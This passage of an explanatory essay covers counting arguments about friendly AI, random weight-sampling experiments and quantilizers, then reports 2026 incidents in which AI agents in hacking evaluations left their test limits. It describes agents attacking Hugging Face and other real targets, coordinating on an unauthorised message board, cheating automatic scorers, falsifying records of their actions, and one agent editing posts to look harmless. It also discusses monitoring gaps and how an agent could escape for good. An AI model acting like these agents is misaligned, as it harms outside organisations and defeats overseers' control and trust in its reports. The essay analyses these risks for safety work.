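A commenter answered that the ambiguity hardly matters if friendly minds are a tiny share on almost any way of counting. Some of the possible weight settings of an enormous neural network would give a superintelligence, the commenter argued, but only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly. The reply drew an analogy with DNA: perhaps only a vanishing fraction of the possible genomes for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs without much difficulty. Nobody knows how hard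 it is to set up a selection process that reliably produces minds that won't kill us. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the post's author accepted that counting arguments should carry some weight, but less the further they are from how developers train real systems.

The same commenter suggested, purely as an illustration, that a random superintelligent network might have one chance in 10^9,999 of being friendly, and that training then improves the odds. Overcoming those odds takes only about 33,000 bits of evidence, which on Shannon's estimates is the information in 25,000 to 55,000 characters of English, a tiny part of the text used to train a language model. But the evidence must distinguish a friendly mind from one that only acts friendly in training, and even a million examples on which the two behave identically provide no such evidence.

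### Drawing weights at random

Experiments can partly answer whether we can learn anything about trained networks from the number of possible ones. Researchers can draw a network's weights at random, discard every network that gets the training examples wrong, and compare the rest with networks produced by ordinary training. Like Bensinger's draw, this one is conditioned on success.

For *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Chris Mingard and colleagues trained networks many times on the same data and recorded how often each pattern of answers appeared on a test set. They then estimated mathematically how often random weights that fit the training data would give each pattern, since drawing enough of them would have taken far too long. The two frequencies agreed closely. The training method had some effect, but it usually mattered less than how common a pattern was among the random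 weights.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew neural networks at random until they found some that fit the training data. This is feasible only with very little data. If a random network's answer to each yes-or-no question is like a coin toss, fitting 16 examples takes about 65,000 draws, and fitting 100 would take about 10^30. On tasks small enough to try, the networks found this way did about as well on new examples as trained ones, because networks that generalise are common among those that fit.

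Later work found limits to this agreement. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein reported in 2024 that making networks wider improved trained networks but not randomly drawn ones, so that benefit came from the training method. In 2025 Adam Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume of weight settings around particular trained networks and found that networks that generalise badly occupy smaller regions, so a random draw is less likely to land on one. They also found that earlier methods had underestimated such volumes by millions of orders of magnitude, so any argument that depends on the exact figures is still weak.

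These experiments support Belrose and Pope's claim that counting functions is misleading, and their critics' claim that a suitable count of weights can predict what training will produce. They don't show which count favours schemers. The networks were mostly small image classifiers, which have no long-term goals, and nobody has measured what share of the weight settings that let a capable AI perform well in training would also make it a schemer.

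### Choosing from the best plans

If we know the distribution an AI draws its plans from, we can limit the harm from choosing the better ones. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A *quantilizer* starts with a base distribution, such as the plans a competent person might suggest. It ranks the plans by how well each is expected to achieve the goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to the base probabilities. An ordinary maximiser would take the single best plan.

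Suppose one plan in a million from the base distribution would cause a disaster, and q is one in a thousand. In the worst case, every disastrous plan scores so well that it falls in the best thousandth. Those plans then make up a millionth out of a thousandth, or one in a thousand of the plans from which the quantilizer picks. In general,

P(bad plan from the quantilizer) ≤ P(bad plan from the base) / q,

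because picking within the best fraction multiplies the probability of each plan there by 1/q and reduces the probability of every other plan to zero. Nobody has to know which plans are bad. A maximiser has no such limit, since if the highest-scoring plan is a disaster it will choose that plan every time.

The measure of optimisation power shows what the choice of q buys. A quantilizer always picks a plan worth at least log₂(1/q) bits.

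| q | Optimisation power, at least | Chance of disaster per choice, at most | Over 1,000 independent choices, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1/10 | 3.3 bits | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1/1,000 | 10 bits | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 20 bits | 1 | 100% |

Developers often sample n answers from a language model and keep the one that scores best, and a similar bound applies here. Any particular kind of bad answer is at most n times as likely as in a single sample, because it has to appear among the n answers before the developer can choose it.

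The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If 99% of its plans are lethal, as Bensinger expects of random plans for brain emulation, dividing that share by q puts the upper limit on the chance of a lethal plan above 1, which rules out nothing. A base of human suggestions would be much safer, but the bound also limits the chance of a good result. If one human suggestion in a trillion would achieve brain emulation, choosing from the best thousandth raises the chance of success to one in a billion at most. To make success likely on a single draw, q would have to be about one in a trillion. The quantilizer would then be picking at random from the plans that work, as in Bensinger's draw but starting from human suggestions, and its safety would depend on how many of those plans are lethal.

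## AI agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. An *agent* is a language model that works on a task by itself, sometimes for days, by running commands and reacting to the results. The investigations that followed produced counts that help to estimate how often an AI system picks a plan its developers would forbid. The counts are also relevant to an older claim that an AI system could escape human control by chance.

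### "Things that can happen, eventually will"

Two people argued over this claim in a 2025 online discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A defender of the book said that developers keep training AI systems to be relentless in solving problems because this makes them more useful. In the defender's view, as such a system becomes more capable, it will "eventually stumble into strategies" for getting around its safeguards, since those strategies help with many tasks.

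A sceptic objected that this relied on the principle that "things that can happen, eventually will", which "proves way too much". The defender agreed that being possible is not enough, because monkeys at keyboards would need "bazillions of years" to produce Shakespeare. The defender therefore added two conditions: some process must steer towards the outcome, and no other process may steer away from it. If both hold, the outcome will probably happen, within a time that depends on how fast the steering works. Evolution may take millions of years to do what engineers do in thousands.

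The defender also acknowledged a limit on what such an argument can predict. An observer of the early Earth might have foreseen that living things would develop some kind of wiggling appendage, but not that they would develop into birds. Many different changes would have produced an appendage, which made that outcome more likely.

The sceptic accepted the amended argument but said the same reasoning implies that safe superintelligence is on its way. No law of physics rules out a superintelligence that leaves people alive, many people are trying to build one, and nobody is trying to build one that kills everyone.

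Two outcomes can't both be inevitable if each rules out the other. The sceptic's example was a baby whose first word could be "Mama" or "Papa". Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that a safe superintelligence arrives and prevents any unsafe one, and a 1% chance of the reverse. Either would be certain to arrive eventually if the other were impossible. When both are possible, the chance that the safe one comes first is 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds.

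This reply is weaker if safe systems don't prevent unsafe ones. Thousands of well-behaved systems could run alongside one that escapes, and each new system would be another attempt. Escape would then eventually be certain unless the chance per system kept falling fast enough, as with the yearly risk of nuclear war. The defender allowed for this by adding "unless stopped" to the principle, and did not apply the principle to AI in the near future. The disagreement is therefore about how strongly developers' training pushes systems towards forbidden strategies, and how strongly their safeguards counteract this.

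### Counts from the summer of 2026

The largest incident began when OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did. The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read themselves.

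OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended most of them to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and used it to send over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol running without some of its usual safeguards.

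Later that month, something similar happened on a smaller scale at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 runs at a hacking exercise. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

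After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own past test runs. In six of them, across three incidents, Claude models had reached the public internet, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026).

| Tests | Runs | Runs affected | Rate | Runs needed for a 99% chance of at least one case, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
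| AISI, all seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 54 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 20 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 159 |
| AISI, the other five models | 44 | 0 | Probably below 7% | Unknown |
| Anthropic's audit | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% | 108,000 |

The overall rate of 8.2% applies only to this mix of models. In 54 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol alone, the chance of at least one case would be 79%, and for the five models with no cases it might be close to zero.

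The rate in Anthropic's audit is about 1,900 times lower than AISI's. Much of the difference probably comes from internet access. AISI gave its agents access deliberately, whereas InfoQ attributes the Claude cases to mistakes in the network settings. An agent without internet access can't attack anyone online, so including its runs lowers the rate. If only 600 of Anthropic's runs had been able to reach the internet, for example, the six cases would be 1% of those runs.

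The Hugging Face attack was a single attack by 700 agents, so it would be misleading to use their share of all agents (3.5% if there were, say, 20,000) as the chance of success per attempt.

### Sixty characters typed at random

A standard English keyboard can type 95 different characters, counting capitals, symbols and the space. If an attack depended on one particular command of 60 characters, there would be

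95^60 ≈ 4.6 × 10^118

strings to choose from, so a monkey would type the right one about once in 10^119 attempts. Woodcock and Falletta's chimpanzees, given such keyboards and left to type until the heat death of the universe, would have about a one in 700,000 chance of ever producing it.

At the rate AISI observed, the chance of at least one unsanctioned action in N independent runs is

1 − (112/122)^N.

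This passes 50% at nine runs and 99% at 54.

This comparison understates the monkey's chance, because many different commands might work and an agent tries many commands in each run. But even if 10^24 commands of this length would work and the monkey got a million attempts, its chance per run would be about 2 × 10^−89, far below 8%.

An agent does better than chance because its training makes it likely to write working commands, and it can see what each command does before it writes the next. Training and feedback therefore guide every step of the search, although nobody guided the agent towards attacking a real company.

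Accidents still play a part in such a search. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was looking for solutions to its task and "stumbled upon" an application that belonged to another company's customer. It found no solutions there, but it gained a base that agents later used in the attack. Nobody could have predicted that particular find, but it was much more predictable that one of tens of thousands of persistent agents would come across something useful.

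### One agent's discovery

The figure of 54 runs depends on the runs being independent, which they were not. They used the same models, software and instructions, so a flaw in any of these could affect many runs at once. In some of the institute's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits.

Suppose one test set-up in ten has a flaw that makes 82% of its runs go wrong, and runs in the other nine never do. The average rate is still 8.2%. But if all 54 runs use the same set-up, the chance that any go wrong is only 10%, because it depends almost entirely on whether that set-up is flawed. If it is, about 44 of the 54 runs will go wrong. The 99% chance would require running each of the 54 tests in its own separately built set-up.

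AISI reports that one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and that later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. Some of the ten affected runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one did. If only five went wrong independently, it would take about 110 runs to have a 99% chance of at least one going wrong, or about 560 if only one did.

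Sharing had a much larger effect at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues trace the main message board to a single agent, which had concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. The board had posts from 53 agents after three hours and 76 after six. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed that it worked. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%.

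In a simple model, sharing changes how many agents end up with a discovery, but not the chance that at least one of them makes it. Suppose 1,200 agents each have a one in 10,000 chance of making some discovery. The chance that at least one makes it is about 11%. The expected number of agents that end up with it is 0.12 if they can't communicate, and 11% of 1,200, or about 136, if they can and everyone hears about it.

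Sharing matters even more when an attack needs several discoveries. Suppose it needs three, which agents can make in any order, and each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of making each one.

| | Chance that some agent has all three |
|---|---|
| No communication | 1.2 × 10^−9 |
| Every discovery shared | 0.14%, or about 1 in 700 |

An agent working without communication has to make all three discoveries itself, but agents that communicate can make one each, which makes the attack about a million times more likely. Later agents could build on partial successes recorded on the message board, as in cumulative selection. Wijk and colleagues believe this let the agents reach several milestones that even a very long-running agent probably could not have reached alone.

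If the message board had been a freak accident, a repeat would have been unlikely. OpenAI unintentionally tested this. Its agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and in early July its engineers erased the board when they rebuilt the affected system, not having grasped the board's importance. Within a day of the tests restarting, agents created a new one. About five hours later, another agent set up the main board without knowing about the first.

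As with Blount's revived bacteria, the repeat suggests that something about the starting point made the event likely, in this case probably training. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It believes this communication began as a side effect of teaching agents to work together on tasks where it was allowed.

### Search, security or motive

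People have mainly explained the incidents as determined problem-solving, as poor security, or as a sign that the agents had bad motives.

AISI says its agents acted as they did fundamentally to complete their assigned task. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genies in stories who grant wishes in ways the wisher never wanted.

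The OpenAI agents' written reasoning mostly fits this explanation. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score their work, or access to it | 97 |
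| Solutions to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures are rough. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications in detail, and the classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing, so it may have made the agents' reasons look better than they were.

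The tasks the agents were stuck on provide stronger evidence. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198, which make up only 22% of the set. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. If agents had gone out of bounds at random, their tasks should have been a fair sample of the whole set. Many of the unsolved tasks may have had no solution, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way.

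The attack also could not have improved the agents' scores. Most of them already had the correct answer through cheating, but believed the scoring program would check how they had got it. OpenAI's version did not check this. The agents pursued a goal with great persistence on a false assumption, which is hard to explain as either chance or a plan to get free.

Agents also went outside the test's limits in some of the institute's runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior.

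Other accounts focus more on security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in July didn't know how significant it was. The monitoring OpenAI used on many other systems was not running on these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

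AISI likewise had no system for monitoring these runs live, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. On this view, the target was large because the testers had left so much of the outside world within reach, and the agents needed only ordinary persistence to find part of it.

The best support for this view is a measurement OpenAI made after the incident. Running ExploitGym with ChatGPT's instructions and controlling software could reduce the tendency to break into surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. How much this helps depends on the number of attempts. If the institute's rate of 8.2% fell a hundredfold, a 99% chance of at least one case would require about 5,600 independent runs instead of 54. A company that launches tens of thousands of agents at a time would still expect some cases.

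Poor security can't explain the differences between models, since all seven attempted the same exercise at the institute. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, while five other models never did in 44 runs. Some Mythos runs may have built on earlier ones, which would weaken the contrast somewhat, but the models evidently still acted differently when given similar opportunities.

OpenAI identified four kinds of misalignment, or behaviour that developers did not intend, in the agents: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent paused over the harm it might do, then went ahead when another agent posted its approval.

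According to Wijk and colleagues, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but might produce information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this. Other agents refused to join in at all.

Little of this suggests that the agents wanted freedom from human control. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents that planned to falsify records of their actions gave their reason as fooling the automatic scorer, and did not mention deceiving people. AISI's most serious case is more worrying in this respect, because when someone publicly challenged the agent's code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI has not established when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world.

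The three explanations are compatible. Persistent search produced many attempts, weak security let more of them succeed, and poor restraint led agents to use openings they knew were off limits. The tests largely met the defender's two conditions from the 2025 exchange, because the agents were strongly pushed to solve their tasks and much of what normally restrains them was switched off. The incidents support the amended argument under those conditions. The hundredfold reduction supports the sceptic's point that people are also steering agents away from such behaviour, with some success.

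### Leaving a test and staying out

An agent breaks out of its test when it acts on systems that its testers meant to keep off limits. Yampolskiy's argument is about a *lasting escape*, in which the model would keep running somewhere its developers could not shut it down, even after they noticed.

In the institute's case, the agents had permission to use the internet, and AISI says that none tried to break out of their isolated environment, so this was not a breakout in the strict sense. Staff ended every run within an hour of the security alert.

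OpenAI's agents got past the barriers around their test, and by 19 July some had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. But they still depended on computers that other people controlled. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, and one of them decided to wait for the service to recover.

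To escape for good, an agent would also have to copy its model's files, find computers powerful enough to run them, and keep those computers running while people tried to stop it. Neither OpenAI nor the institute describes an agent doing this. A leading language model is far larger than the Slammer worm, so it would be much harder to copy unnoticed.

If agents go out of bounds in a share p of runs, and a share s of those cases lead to lasting escape, the chance of lasting escape per run is ps. Nobody knows s. The institute's ten runs, Anthropic's six and the Hugging Face attack, counted as one case, make 17 cases with no known lasting escape. Even if all 17 were independent, that record would be compatible with an s as high as 16% or a negligible one.

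If s is one in 10,000, the expected number of lasting escapes over 141,006 runs, the number in Anthropic's audit, would be 0.0006 at the rate the audit found, but about 1.2 at the institute's rate. The same number of runs could be fairly safe or very dangerous, depending on the models and their access to the outside world. The methods for forecasting a language model's rare harmful answers don't solve this problem, because a lasting escape would depend on a long series of actions in a world that reacts to them.

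The value of s is also unlikely to stay constant. The skills that help an agent leave a test, such as finding security flaws, would also help it with the later steps, so p and s could rise together. Detection also matters because agents that run unnoticed have more time. OpenAI's security alert came eleven days after the main message board appeared, and Anthropic found its cases only by reviewing old runs. In at least 96 of the transcripts from OpenAI, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, though the investigators saw only small trials of this.

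Developers have since tried to lower both numbers. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It is also training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. The new rating appeared in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. Anthropic kept it in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

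Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the new model is much less likely than other recent models to act outside its limits. The company's tests now include impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. These are a developer's tests of its own model, and they measure only p, the chance that an agent acts outside its limits. A simulated scenario can't show whether an agent could stay out of reach in the real world. Even if p fell tenfold, running ten times as many agents would bring the expected number of incidents back to where it was.
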